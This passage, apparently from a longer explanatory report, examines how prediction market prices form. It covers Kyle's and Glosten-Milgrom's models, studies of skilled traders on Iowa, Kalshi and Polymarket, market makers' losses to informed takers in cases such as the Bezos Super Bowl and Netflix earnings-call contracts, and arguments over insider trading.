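If the research costs $500, it is profitable only in the busy market. In the quiet one it would earn just $100 before that cost, so nobody does it and the price stays at its starting point. With these numbers, research becomes worthwhile once σu exceeds 5,000 contracts. The cut-off is less sharp if market makers can't see whether anyone has done the research. If they were sure that nobody had, they would stop moving the price in response to orders, and a researcher could then make a very large profit. This is Grossman and Stiglitz's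 paradox again, and it implies that someone will occasionally research the quiet market.

In Kyle's model, market makers clear all orders at one price, whereas market makers on an order book must post offers in advance and use the spread to protect themselves. The result that half the variance remains applies only to a single round of trading. When trading is continuous, the informed trader buys gradually, and by the end the price reflects everything that trader knows.

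Kyle assumes normal distributions, which only approximate a binary contract. In the example, they put the value below zero or above $1 about 1% of the time. The approximation is poor when the average value is close to $0 or $1, because a contract worth 3 cents on average can't have a standard deviation above 17 cents. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* notes that Back and Baruch adapted the model in 2004 to an asset worth either 0 or 1.

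### When informed traders run short of money

Kyle's informed trader is indifferent to risk and can afford any number of contracts. Kyle acknowledges that uninformed trading would destabilise prices if that trader disliked risk. A limited budget has a similar effect. Buying 100,000 contracts at 60 cents costs $60,000. If the informed trader can afford only a tenth of the ideal order, and the market makers know this, the uninformed orders obscure it. Trading then removes about 1% of the variance in the busy market instead of half. In the quiet market, $600 is enough for the full order, so the price there is more accurate. The busy market would regain its accuracy if nine more traders with the same research and budget joined it.

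Black argued that more uninformed trading attracts informed traders and encourages them to bet more, but never enough to remove all the noise from prices. Informed traders limit their bets because larger positions carry more risk and because they can't be sure that the price doesn't already reflect their information. In his view, uninformed trading therefore makes a market more liquid but its prices less accurate.

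A price is more likely to stay wrong when uninformed traders all bet the same way. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, studied informed traders who bet against these traders but may need their money back before the others change their minds. Someone who sells an overpriced asset today may have to buy it back tomorrow at an even higher price. Informed traders therefore bet cautiously, and the price can stay wrong even if the asset's true value is certain.

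Settlement partly protects prediction markets from the crowd's mistakes, because a trader who can wait until a contract settles needn't care what the crowd does in the meantime. De Long and colleagues acknowledge that if an asset had a known final date and payout, informed traders would bet without limit against any wrong price. But the problem persists, they add, when the payout is uncertain, as it is for nearly every contract worth forecasting. They also find that prices come closer to true value when informed traders can wait longer than the crowd's mood lasts. A mistaken crowd could distort the price of a contract on the 2028 election for years, whereas a contract on tonight's match settles within hours.

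Their best-known result, that uninformed traders can earn more on average than informed ones, doesn't apply to prediction markets. It depends on an asset that somebody must hold and whose holders earn extra for bearing the risk. In a prediction market, every YES contract has a matching NO, so one group's gain is the other's loss.

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, add that people who know how to correct prices often invest other people's money, which their clients may withdraw when it is needed most. In their numerical example, an asset will certainly be worth $1, but pessimists would hold its price at 70 cents. Specialists with 20 cents to invest per unit of the asset raise the price to 90 cents. The pessimists then become gloomier, and the specialists' clients see losses and withdraw money, which leaves the specialists with 16 cents. They have to sell some of what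 they own just when the asset is the best bargain. The price falls to 76 cents, compared with 80 cents if they had still had 20 cents to invest.

Traders who used their own money to pay for their contracts in full can't be forced to sell this way. The example becomes more relevant to prediction markets as funds with outside investors enter them and exchanges allow borrowing. Even without forced sales, a trader whose whole budget is already in the contract can't buy more when its price falls.

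### What each view predicts

Tetlock (2008), in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, applied both lines of thought to prediction markets. In Kyle's model, uninformed trading lets informed traders bet more and gives them more reason to do research. Busier markets should then have prices at least as accurate as those in quieter ones, and more accurate where research is expensive. If informed traders lack money or patience, high volume may instead reflect uninformed enthusiasm that nobody can offset. Busier markets would then have less accurate prices, especially when bettors favour the same side and settlement is far away.

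Comparing busy and quiet markets can't easily decide between these predictions unless the comparison accounts for the cost of information. Kyle's model predicts that extra volume makes no difference to accuracy when the relevant facts are free, so finding no benefit from volume on such questions would not count against the model.

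## Who trades, and whose trades move the price

In Kyle's model, one trader knows what the contract is worth and everyone else trades at random. Real exchanges don't record who knows what, so researchers infer it from how people trade and how much they earn. Many test some version of the marginal-trader hypothesis, the idea that a market of mostly biased people can still produce an accurate price because a few active, unbiased traders set it.

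### Twenty-two traders in Iowa

*Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) tested the hypothesis on the first Iowa market, which covered the 1988 presidential election. Its 192 traders, all members of the university, put in a total of $4,967. A share in George H. W. Bush paid $2.50 times his fraction of the vote, so a price of $1.25 implied that he would get 50%. The market's forecast of his winning margin was off by less than one percentage point.

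Traders favored their own candidate in both their judgments and their trades. After the third debate, 80% of traders who supported Michael Dukakis thought he had done better than Bush, compared with 22% of those who supported Bush. Among those trading Bush shares on an average day, 62% of Bush supporters bought more than they sold, compared with 31% of Dukakis supporters.

Forsythe and colleagues then looked for traders who might have corrected this. They focused on active market makers, whom they called marginal traders. To qualify, a trader needed a standing offer within two cents of the day's last price, or an offer that somebody accepted, on at least three days in the last three weeks of the campaign. Only 22 people qualified. They had invested $56 each on average, compared with $21 for the others, and their median return was 9.6%, compared with zero. Bush and Dukakis supporters in this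 group traded alike.

Forsythe and colleagues also consider whether the market was just lucky, or whether the two camps' biases happened to cancel out. They argue against luck by citing seven later election markets, of which all but one worked well. The exception was a market on the 1990 Senate race in Illinois, and they blame its failure mostly on lack of interest, which can leave a market without the marginal traders who would correct its price. They argue against cancelling biases by noting that Bush's supporters held slightly less than half of the money by election day, too little to explain a price that correctly favoured him.

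This result depends partly on how marginal traders are defined. People whose offers are always close to the last price will appear to set it whatever they know, and they also earn the spread. Forsythe and colleagues thought that these traders could also recognise real news, because they traded against the price movement on 52 of 64 days without news. But standing offers produce that pattern automatically, since buyers push the price up by accepting makers' offers to sell, so makers sell as the price rises. The Iowa data show that a small group of makers traded between two biased camps, but they are weaker evidence that the group knew more about the election.

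Takers on the Iowa markets broke basic pricing rules 37.7% of the time on average, compared with 5.39% for makers. One such rule is never to pay more for a position than it would cost to get it another way.

### The same hypothesis on a large exchange

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymous records from Kalshi of every trade in its election markets in the month before the 2024 vote. About 193,000 people took part; 86% were men and half were under 30. The table groups them by how often they traded.

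| Trades placed | Share of traders | Share of volume | Return | Money on Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 28% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 53% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 54% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 61% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 66% |

Crane and Strumpf found that most of Kalshi's trading volume came from strongly Democratic areas, although critics had said that its price favoured Donald Trump because its traders did. The two researchers estimated each trader's politics from the local vote to see whether people bet on their own side, counting someone in a zip code that voted 80% for Trump as 80% Republican. Among people who made a single trade, Republicans put about 7 percentage points more of their money on Republican candidates than Democrats did. The gap was 4.5 points among those with 11 to 100 trades and disappeared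 among those with more than 100.

This evidence suggests that the traders who set the price were the ones whose politics didn't affect their bets. Data from PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, which capped stakes, are consistent with this. Registered Republicans there put 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap kept people who trade for profit from taking positions large enough to set the price.

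However, volume overstates how much the busiest traders dominated, because it counts every resale of the same contract. Traders with 100 trades or fewer produced 7% of Kalshi's election volume, but Crane and Strumpf's figures imply that they supplied 37% of the money spent on contracts that favoured one party. If the price is close to an average of beliefs weighted by money at stake, these traders had much more influence than their share of volume suggests.

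The missing partisan gap does not prove that the busiest traders had unbiased opinions. Among people with more than 100 trades, four-fifths of the volume came from those who held both sides of a contract, as market makers do, and such positions reveal little about what anyone believes. Busy traders who stuck to one side still showed a partisan gap of 4.8 points. They also profited from Trump's victory, but as Crane and Strumpf acknowledge, one election is not enough to distinguish skill from luck.

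Kalshi's markets on 24 House districts are the closest these data come to a test in thin markets. They opened six days before the election and drew $236,000 in total, about $10,000 each. FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model was more accurate than Kalshi in 20 of the 24, although it was much less accurate than Kalshi on the presidency. Six days of trading in one election are too few to separate the effect of thinness from bad luck, but the hypothesis would predict this result if skilled traders saw too little money there to be worth their time.

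### Three per cent of Polymarket's accounts

Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Market Accuracy*, searched for skilled traders across the whole of Polymarket. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that they analysed 1.72 million accounts that had traded $13.76 billion in 210,322 markets. The contracts opened after the start of 2023 and settled by the end of 2025. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte) adds that the researchers required at least 10 trades per account.

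To distinguish skill from luck, the researchers used a sign-randomisation test. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site, a computer reverses the direction of an account's trades at random 10,000 times and compares the results with what the account actually earned.

Suppose an account bets $50 on each of 20 even-money contracts and wins 15, for a profit of $500. If the computer picks sides at random 10,000 times, only about 200 attempts do as well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Another account wins a single even-money bet of $50,000. Its profit is a hundred times as large, but half of the random attempts match it, so under this test the win is not evidence of skill.

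The test classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled. LeCompte reports that these accounts and the market makers, another 0.1%, took more than 30% of all profits. About 67% of accounts lost money, and the remaining 30% or so made no more than luck could explain. Only 12% of the top earners were in the skilled group, according to crypto.news' *Polymarket's smart money is just 3% of users, study finds*, so large profits are a poor guide to skill. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites a finding that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users collected 76.5% of the profits, which could reflect either an expert elite or a few people who placed enormous bets and won.

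Some accounts will pass any such test by luck. If 1% of unskilled accounts did, that would be about 17,000 "skilled" traders among 1.72 million. It is better evidence that 44% of the skilled group qualified again when the researchers tested the same accounts on other events. If they had all been lucky the first time, only about 1% would have qualified again at that error rate. About 60% of the lucky winners went on to lose money. So the skilled group includes people with real ability, along with an unknown number who were lucky or whose advantage didn't last.

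These accounts also moved prices. The Jerusalem Post reports that about 3% of traders tended to react first to new information and were responsible for most of the price discovery, the process by which trading brings a price closer to the eventual outcome. The 1,950 accounts that the researchers flagged as suspected insiders don't explain this, because each concentrated on a single event.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues conclude that prices are accurate because of an informed minority, not the wisdom of crowds. That minority is 3.14% of 1.72 million accounts, or about 54,000, which is still a large crowd by most standards and 280 times the size of the entire Iowa market of 1988. The skilled traders also need the other accounts, whose losses pay for their research. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* indicates the scale of such losses.

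*The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* found that tennis betting prices became less informative when a rival event drew bettors away. This fits the objection, though there are two possible explanations. The departing bettors may have known something themselves, or their money may have kept informed bettors interested.

A theory by the economist Siemroth explains how a few people could be enough. Traders with more money do more research because they have more to gain from it, and they can buy enough contracts to move the price. In a thin market, this works only if at least one such trader turns up. Polymarket's 54,000 skilled accounts are about one for every four markets in the sample. Each can trade in many markets, and they probably gather where there is most to win, so some markets will have hundreds and others none. Readers can't tell from the 3% figure for the whole platform which kind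 of market a particular price comes from.

### Automated traders and the price of being right

A study by Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego seems to contradict this one. He examined 222 million prediction market trades and split each group's returns into what the group earned by picking the right side and what it earned by getting a good price. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises his results: ordinary traders lost money despite picking the winner more than half the time, while automated traders picked it about half the time and made nine-figure profits.

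Traders can be right most of the time and still lose money if they pay too much. Someone who always pays 70 cents for favourites that win 65% of the time loses an average of 5 cents per contract. In the thin stadium market, a program that buys at 38 cents and sells at 44 earns 6 cents per contract without predicting the outcome. Speed and persistence also help. Automated accounts made 89 trades per active day, compared with 2.2 for other accounts, according to MyToken's *The House Always Wins*.

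The two studies are compatible if the traders who earn the most differ from those who bring new information. A program that adjusts its offers within a second of public news helps keep prices current, but it can't supply facts that nobody has made public. It can also make money when the price is inaccurate. A Bloomberg News analysis published by The Edge Singapore found that a tiny group of apparently automated accounts took most of the winners' profits on Polymarket from the start of 2025, while everyone else together lost $131 million. These figures measure profits and losses, so they don't establish how much less accurate prices would be without the programs.

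### Makers, takers and long shots

Kalshi's records show who posted each offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker), so researchers don't have to guess. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) used these records in *Makers and Takers* to study 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Prices predicted outcomes well, and improved as settlement approached, but showed a clear favourite-longshot bias. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

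If buyers of a 5-cent contract lose 60% of their money on average, the contract pays out about 2% of the time, so its price overstates the chance by a factor of 2.5. The other side gains much less in percentage terms, since someone who pays 95 cents for NO and wins 98% of the time earns about 3% on average. This difference is how the average return across all contracts could be about −20% even though, apart from fees, each trade only moves money from one person to another.

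Makers and takers both did badly on long shots, but takers did worse. Takers also paid a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars, while makers paid no fee. On a 5-cent contract, the fee is nearly 7% of the stake, which is far too small to explain a 60% loss.

Bürgi and colleagues explain the difference by who chooses to be a taker. In the thin stadium market, someone who thinks the chance is 60% will pay 44 cents at once. Someone who thinks it is 43% will bid 40 cents and wait, at the risk that nobody accepts. Takers therefore tend to have more extreme opinions, and they pay more to act on them. The researchers also assume that everyone tends to overestimate small probabilities slightly, which explains why makers lose on long shots too. With modest disagreement between traders, their model reproduces the pattern in Kalshi's prices.

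This matters for anyone quoting the last trade price in a thin market. If the last trade was a purchase of a long shot, its price is what an unusually optimistic taker agreed to pay. The study doesn't measure the problem in the thinnest markets, because it leaves out contracts with less than $1,000 of volume or a final spread above 20 cents. Even so, half of the contracts it includes had less than about $9,000 of volume, and the median trade was $35.

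The favorite-longshot bias measured on Polymarket depends on how trades are weighted. Rivero-Wildemauwe's *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) examined 588 million trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar. The loss was 6.3 cents when each contract was weighted equally, and buyers gained 4.1 cents when related contracts were first grouped by event. Much of the loss must therefore come from contracts that attracted heavy buying, so marking down every cheap contract by the same amount would be a mistake. The tenth of accounts that most habitually bought long shots made 26.6% of such purchases the following month, and their returns were similar to everyone else's, so the losses don't come mainly from a small group of gamblers.

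### Where the uninformed money goes

If informed traders follow uninformed money, they should be most common in sport, which together with parlays makes up about 85% of Kalshi's volume. Rivero-Wildemauwe's finding that the favourite-longshot bias was robust in Polymarket's politics and cryptocurrency markets but absent in sport is consistent with this. Skilled bettors may have removed the bias in sport, but sports traders can also copy bookmakers' odds, which don't exist for most political questions.

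Money lost on football does little for the accuracy of other markets, because a researcher who studies bank failures can only win what people have bet on bank failures. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and financial crises, with a total volume of $3.8 billion. The average volume is $1.3 million per market, but the median is only $82,000. If a well-informed trader could turn 2% of the median market's volume into profit, they would earn $1,640, which might pay for a couple of days of research.

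Specialists sometimes trade in obscure markets. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, found that markets with wider spreads had lower forecast errors. It attributes this to niche markets that attract informed specialists and few casual traders. The result suggests that a wide spread doesn't always mean a bad price. But forecast errors also depend on how predictable the events are, and a market on something nearly certain can have a wide spread because hardly anyone wants to bet on it. A comparison across different questions can't easily separate the two explanations.

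### When the mix of traders changes

The mix of traders in a market can change within hours. On Intrade, new opinion polls attracted uninformed traders, and election prices reflected the available information less well just after a poll came out. Prices recovered only when more experienced traders arrived over the following hours. A burst of trading after a poll is therefore poor evidence that the price reflects the poll accurately, and a reader who waits a few hours will often get a better forecast. The wait may be longer in a thin market, where experienced traders may not be watching.

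The traders who move a price are sometimes on a different exchange from the one that displays it. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 presidential election, using a standard method from stock market research to estimate how much each contributed to changes in their shared price. Polymarket and Betfair, a British betting exchange, together accounted for nearly 85% of the total. Bookmakers' prices mostly followed, while Kalshi began to contribute within weeks of opening its election markets.

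Prices on different exchanges don't follow each other perfectly. Crane and Strumpf found that Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 cents more than Kalshi's over the last month of the campaign. But a larger gap would have encouraged people to buy on one exchange and sell on the other, so a small platform could offer a reasonable price on the presidency without many informed traders of its own. If only one exchange lists a contract, a reasonable price depends on informed traders using that exchange.

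## How market makers cope with traders who know more

Informed traders can correct a price only if somebody has posted an offer for them to accept. The market makers who post these offers lose money to informed traders and can't tell in advance which traders are informed. Economists call this problem adverse selection. For example, the people keenest to buy at 44 cents may be keen because they know the contract will pay $1.

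### A spread that pays for losses

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) derives the prices a maker should post. The maker is a dealer on a stock exchange who has no expenses, doesn't mind risk and faces enough competition to earn nothing on average. Takers arrive one at a time, and each can buy one share, sell one or leave.

In a prediction market version, the event has even odds and a share a of takers know the outcome. The rest are equally likely to buy or sell YES, whatever the price. Suppose the maker offers YES at a price A. Informed takers buy only if the event is going to happen, so the chance that the next taker is an informed buyer is a/2, and the maker then loses 1 − A. The chance that the next taker is an uninformed buyer is (1 − a)/2, and the maker then gains A − ½ on average. The maker breaks even when

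a/2 × (1 − A) = (1 − a)/2 × (A − ½),

which gives an ask of A = (1 + a)/2. The same reasoning gives a bid of (1 − a)/2, so the spread is simply a.

If 10% of takers know the outcome, the maker bids 45 cents and asks 55. Out of 1,000 takers, about 500 buy YES. The 50 informed buyers cost the maker 45 cents each, or $22.50, and the 450 uninformed buyers bring in an average of 5 cents each, also $22.50. The maker breaks even, and the uninformed traders pay for the informed traders' profits through the spread. If 40% of takers know the outcome, the maker has to quote 30 and 70 cents to break even.

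The ask also equals the maker's estimate of the event's probability if the next taker buys. After a purchase at 55 cents, the maker thinks the event is 55% likely and moves the quotes to about 50 and 60. Each purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + a)/(1 − a), where a is the share of informed takers, and each sale divides them by the same number. With 10% of takers informed, the maker needs about 88 trades on average to become 90% sure of either outcome. With 40% informed, it takes about six. A higher share of informed takers makes trading more expensive at first, but the spread also narrows sooner. If only ten people trade and one of them is informed, the maker will usually still be unsure at the end.

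### When no spread is wide enough

*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes a description of market making in which a wider spread reduces a maker's losses to informed traders and increases its gains from everyone else. Those gains increase only while the other traders keep trading.

Suppose the most that uninformed buyers will pay above 50 cents is spread evenly between zero and 20 cents. If 10% of arriving takers are informed, the maker now has to ask 57.6 cents instead of 55, because 38% of the uninformed buyers refuse to pay that much. If 12% are informed, no ask lets the maker break even, so it stops selling. At any price high enough to limit its losses to informed buyers, too few uninformed buyers remain to cover those losses.

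Glosten and Milgrom give an example in which no ask price breaks even once 30% of traders are insiders, so the market closes. They also argue that a closed market tends to stay closed, because without trades to reveal some of their information, insiders keep their advantage until they leave or the news comes out some other way. Everyone could be better off if a maker accepted losses on some trades and recovered them on others, but makers who have to break even on every trade can't do this. The market can't close if uninformed traders will pay any price, because the maker can then always raise the ask enough to break even.

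An order book that has closed because the market makers left can still look open. It may hold a bid at 5 cents and an offer at 95, while the web page shows the price of a trade made before they left.

### Why bookmakers overprice long shots

Bookmakers face the same problem, and the economist Hyun Song Shin used it to explain the favourite-longshot bias. Shin (1992), in *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, considered a horse race in which some bettors have inside information. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, sets out the model. Insiders know the winner and place a fraction z of the money. Everyone else is certain that one horse or another will win, and the share of them backing each horse equals its true chance, p. The bookmaker then does best to charge a price for each horse proportional to

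√(zp + (1 − z)p²).

Suppose two horses have chances of 90% and 10%, and insiders place 5% of the money. Out of every $100 bet, insiders have $5 on whichever horse wins, while other bettors have $85.50 on the favourite and $9.50 on the long shot. If the long shot wins, insiders therefore hold more than a third of the winning bets, at long odds. To break even, the bookmaker charges 92.3 cents for a claim that pays $1 if the favourite wins and 12.3 cents for the same claim on the long shot. The claim on the favourite costs about 3% more than it is worth, and the claim on the long shot 23% more.

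An earlier version, in Shin's *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders* (1991), has a more extreme result, that the ratio of two horses' prices should be the square root of the ratio of their chances of winning. A bet on a horse nine times as likely to win as its rival would cost only three times as much as a bet on the rival.

*Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims* (Shin, 1993) uses betting prices to estimate how much insider betting there is. Whelan reports that a method based on this work puts insiders' share of the money at 3% to 6% in professional tennis and European football. But the method assumes that bookmakers make no profit on bets and treats any margin they charge as protection against insiders. For an evenly matched contest with no insiders and prices that add up to $1.05, it would estimate that insiders placed 5% of the money.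 Overpriced long shots are therefore weak evidence of insiders, especially since limited budgets and a tendency to overestimate small chances can also raise their prices.

Shin's explanation also applies less directly to an order book, because the bookmaker in his 1991 model has no rivals. A maker on Kalshi who overprices a long shot can expect someone else to offer a lower price.

### Markets on one person and markets on the economy

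Bartlett and O'Hara tested these ideas on 41.6 million Kalshi trades in 478,167 markets, from July 2021 to March 2026. They compared single-name markets with broad-based ones. Single-name markets concern one person or company, for example whether an executive will say a certain word on an earnings call or whether a celebrity will attend the Super Bowl. A few people may know the answer in advance. Broad-based markets concern subjects such as inflation, the S&P 500 and the price of Bitcoin, where nobody is likely to have decisive private knowledge.

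For each market, the researchers added up takers' net purchases of YES in every five-minute interval and measured how far the odds moved with them. After adjusting for volume and price level, they found that the same net purchase moved the odds about twice as far in single-name markets as in other markets. Almost none of this movement later reversed, which suggests that it reflected information. Only 14,801 markets, about 3% of the total, had trades in at least 50 intervals, the minimum for the calculation, so these results provide little evidence about the quietest markets.

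Price impact alone doesn't prove that takers know anything. Orders moved prices even further in weather markets, although nobody has inside information about tomorrow's temperature. Bartlett and O'Hara therefore compared intervals when takers mostly bought the side that eventually won with intervals when they mostly bought the losing side. In single-name markets, orders on the winning side moved the odds about 15 times as far as orders on the losing side. In weather markets, orders on the losing side had an unusually large effect, and that effect was about four times as large in the thinnest third of markets as in the busiest third. Weather traders all see the same forecasts and tend to react together, which moves a thin market a long way. Even the single-name result doesn't show whether takers had private knowledge or acted quickly on public news.

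Spreads were only modestly wider in single-name markets than in other markets, although Glosten and Milgrom's model implies they should be much wider. In trades within five minutes of a fresh quote, takers in single-name markets paid 0.7 to 1.2 cents more per contract, depending on how the researchers weighted the markets. The average taker on Kalshi paid about 3 cents more than the midpoint.

Three cents per contract is far too little to protect a maker from many informed takers. Stock dealers usually resell what they buy, so an informed trade costs them only the few cents that the price moves in the meantime. Prediction market makers mostly hold their contracts until settlement, because informed takers all want the same side and leave them nobody to resell to. Bartlett and O'Hara used Polymarket's records, which identify accounts, and found that makers in single-event markets held 92% of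 their positions to the end. A maker who sells YES at 50 cents to someone who knows the outcome loses 50 cents. Three cents per contract covers such losses only if no more than 6% of takers are informed, the same limit that the formula for the ask gives.

### Who pays the market makers

Bartlett and O'Hara's answer is that makers earn money from uninformed takers in another way besides the spread. Makers will stay as long as

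s + (1 − a)g ≥ aL,

where s is the spread income per contract, g is the extra amount that an uninformed taker overpays, a is again the informed share and L is the loss on a contract sold to an informed taker. If a is 20% and L is 50 cents, makers lose an average of 10 cents per contract to informed takers. The spread brings in 3 cents, so each uninformed taker has to overpay by almost 9 cents on top of it.

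Bartlett and O'Hara call these uninformed takers "quasi-informed", after a 1971 article about people who think they know something and don't. On Kalshi, such people tend to believe that events will happen, so their trades aren't random.

| | Single-name markets | Broad-based markets |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | 15,516 | 462,651 |
| Share of contracts on which the taker bought YES | 60.9% | 56.3% |
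| Share of contracts in markets that settled YES | 32.5% | 39.1% |
| Average excess of YES prices over the frequency of YES | 4.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Share of contracts on which the maker won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Maker's average win | 16.34¢ | 24.21¢ |
| Maker's average loss | 23.13¢ | 26.59¢ |
| Maker's profit per contract | 1.91¢ | 0.82¢ |
| Maker's median profit per market | $4.48 | −$0.01 |

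Makers earned more than twice as much per contract in the markets where they faced better-informed takers. They lost more on each losing contract than they gained on each winning one, but winning contracts were much more common. In single-name markets that settled NO, takers who had bought YES lost $18.2 million to makers, while takers who had bought NO won $12.0 million from them. In those that settled YES, makers lost $1.7 million overall. The winning takers in these figures include lucky guessers as well as people who knew the answer. The calculation leaves out fees and assumes that makers held every contract to settlement.

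The overpayment extends beyond long shots. Single-name contracts priced in the forties settled YES only 37% of the time. So the money that keeps makers in these markets comes from an error in the price, and someone who reads the price as a probability will, on average, overestimate the chance of YES.

A trader could in principle profit from this error, and reduce it, by selling YES in every single-name market. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that a trader who had made only the makers' sales of YES would have earned $9.9 million before fees, more than double what makers earned in total. But that trader's results would have varied over three times as much from market to market as the makers' did, and the worst fifth all came from markets that settled YES, where informed buyers had been right. Makers who also bid for YES pick up cheap contracts that pay off in those markets. Greater volume has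 not removed the error either. Takers' tendency to pick the losing side in single-name markets appeared in late 2024 and strengthened as Kalshi grew.

Makers can also withdraw when orders become one-sided. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading into blocks of $500 and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks had been. In single-name markets priced between 30 and 70 cents, makers earned an average of $41 on the next block when recent orders had been most balanced and lost $12 when they had been most one-sided. The measure didn't predict losses in broad-based markets, where a rush of buying may only mean that Bitcoin has just gone up. It also requires $10,000 of earlier trading, so makers can't use it in markets that never reach that volume.

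### Jeff Bezos and the Super Bowl

In February 2026, Kalshi offered contracts on which celebrities would attend the Super Bowl. The contract on Jeff Bezos opened at 62 cents on February 3 and briefly reached 95. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute the rise to uninformed speculation.

Meanwhile, members of a University of Miami fraternity that includes Bezos's stepson heard that Bezos wasn't going. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Is This Insider Information?* (2026), two bettors said the tip originally came from the stepson, although neither had heard it from him directly. A person familiar with the matter said the stepson placed no bet. The tip spread through the house and its alumni network, and by text message to at least one other campus. Some who heard it bet as much as $10,000.

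On February 4, takers rushed to buy NO, and the YES price fell to about 40 cents. The Wall Street Journal describes a fall from around 70% to less than 30%. Makers had been buying YES from people who knew more than they did, and were losing money at this stage.

But other takers kept buying YES. By the time the market closed, takers had bought 518,000 YES contracts and 370,000 NO contracts. They paid an average of 19 cents for YES, so much of this buying must have happened after the leak had pushed the price down. Bezos did not attend the game on February 8, and the YES buyers lost about $98,000. Their losses covered the roughly $69,000 won by takers who had bought NO, including the insiders, and left the makers with a profit of $29,274, or 3.3 cents per contract.

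A false rumour can attract the same confident betting as a leak. Students across the country heard that the actor Mark Wahlberg would be at the game, and the contract on his attendance stayed near 77 cents until game day. He didn't attend, and market makers earned $1.18 million. People had traded more than $24 million on the question, five times as much as on the next most popular name, Donald Trump, according to NBC Sports' *More than $24 million was bet on whether Mark Wahlberg would attend*. The Bezos market had far less volume, but its price contained real information.

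### "Warner Brothers" and "Warner Bros"

Market makers did much worse in a market on Netflix's earnings call of January 20, 2026. The contract would pay out if any Netflix representative said "Warner Bros" during the call, according to PredictMarketCap's *What will Netflix, Inc. say during their next earnings call?* (2026). Netflix was trying to buy the Warner Bros. studios, so a mention seemed likely.

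About three minutes into the call, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos talked about completing the acquisition, and the YES price jumped to roughly 90 cents. But Bartlett and O'Hara report that he had said "Warner Brothers", and that Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase "Warner Bros". Netflix's published transcript, *FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), prints his words as "Warner Bros. Studios and HBO", which would have misled anyone who relied on it.

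Some takers noticed the difference and began to buy NO. Over the next 40 minutes, as the call went on without the required words, they bought 210,000 NO contracts, while other takers bought 71,000 YES contracts. The price fell below 40 cents. Makers lost $85,407 during the call, but earlier profits reduced their loss over the market's whole life to $75,754.

The takers who bought NO were informed traders but not insiders. They had heard the same call as everyone else but had read the rules more carefully. The makers still lost money to them, as they would have to insiders. Takers in the Bezos market had bought 1.4 YES contracts for every NO, but during the Netflix call they bought three NO contracts for every YES, so the makers' gains from YES buyers didn't cover their losses to NO buyers.

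### Events that nobody is eager to bet on

Few questions attract as much enthusiasm as the Super Bowl. If uninformed takers don't overpay, g in the condition above is zero, and only the spread protects makers. In the thin stadium market described earlier, makers who bid 38 cents and offer at 44 break even only if about 6% of takers know how the council will vote. If council staff and their friends made up 30% of takers, makers would have to bid about 27 cents and offer at about 56 to break even. Makers can also limit their losses by posting smaller orders. A maker who offers 100 contracts at 44 cents can lose at most $56, while one who offers 30,000 can lose $16,800. A wide spread and little depth may therefore be a sensible response to a few well-informed takers.

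A quiet market may also attract a worse mix of takers than a busy one. As in the example of Kyle's model, the possible profit may be too small to pay for research, but an insider already has the information for free and may accept a small profit. Makers then face few takers, a large share of whom may know the answer.

This problem is less severe when nobody can know the outcome in advance. Makers in broad-based markets faced less-informed takers and earned a small average profit even though YES prices there were nearly accurate. Makers are most likely to leave when some traders have private knowledge and the public has little interest in the question, such as whether a regulator will approve a little-known company's application.

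Bartlett and O'Hara conclude that makers don't withdraw from single-name markets, but their sample includes only markets with at least one trade. A market that makers never entered wouldn't appear in it, so their data can't show how often makers stay away. Even when a single-name market did trade and settle, its makers together earned less than $5 half the time, which is hardly enough to pay anyone to keep offers up to date. The average was $306, but most of that profit came from a few popular markets.

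## What insiders reveal and whom they drive away

Insiders cost market makers money, but what insiders know would often improve forecasts. Henry Manne, an American law professor, made the best-known argument for tolerating them in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). He argued that if insiders buy a company's shares before it announces good news, the price starts rising towards its correct level early instead of jumping on the day of the announcement.

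The argument is stronger for prediction markets, the subject of the economist Robin Hanson's *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2008). Stock markets also help companies raise money and investors share risk, so accurate prices are only part of their purpose. Most people who look at a prediction market never trade on it and want only the forecast. If council staff already know how the stadium vote will go, readers would be better off with a price that reflects that knowledge, even if other traders lose money to the staff.

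An insider could matter most in a thin market, where there may be no other source of information. Research may cost traders more than they can earn from it, as in the quiet market in Kyle's model, but an insider already has the information and may still trade on it.

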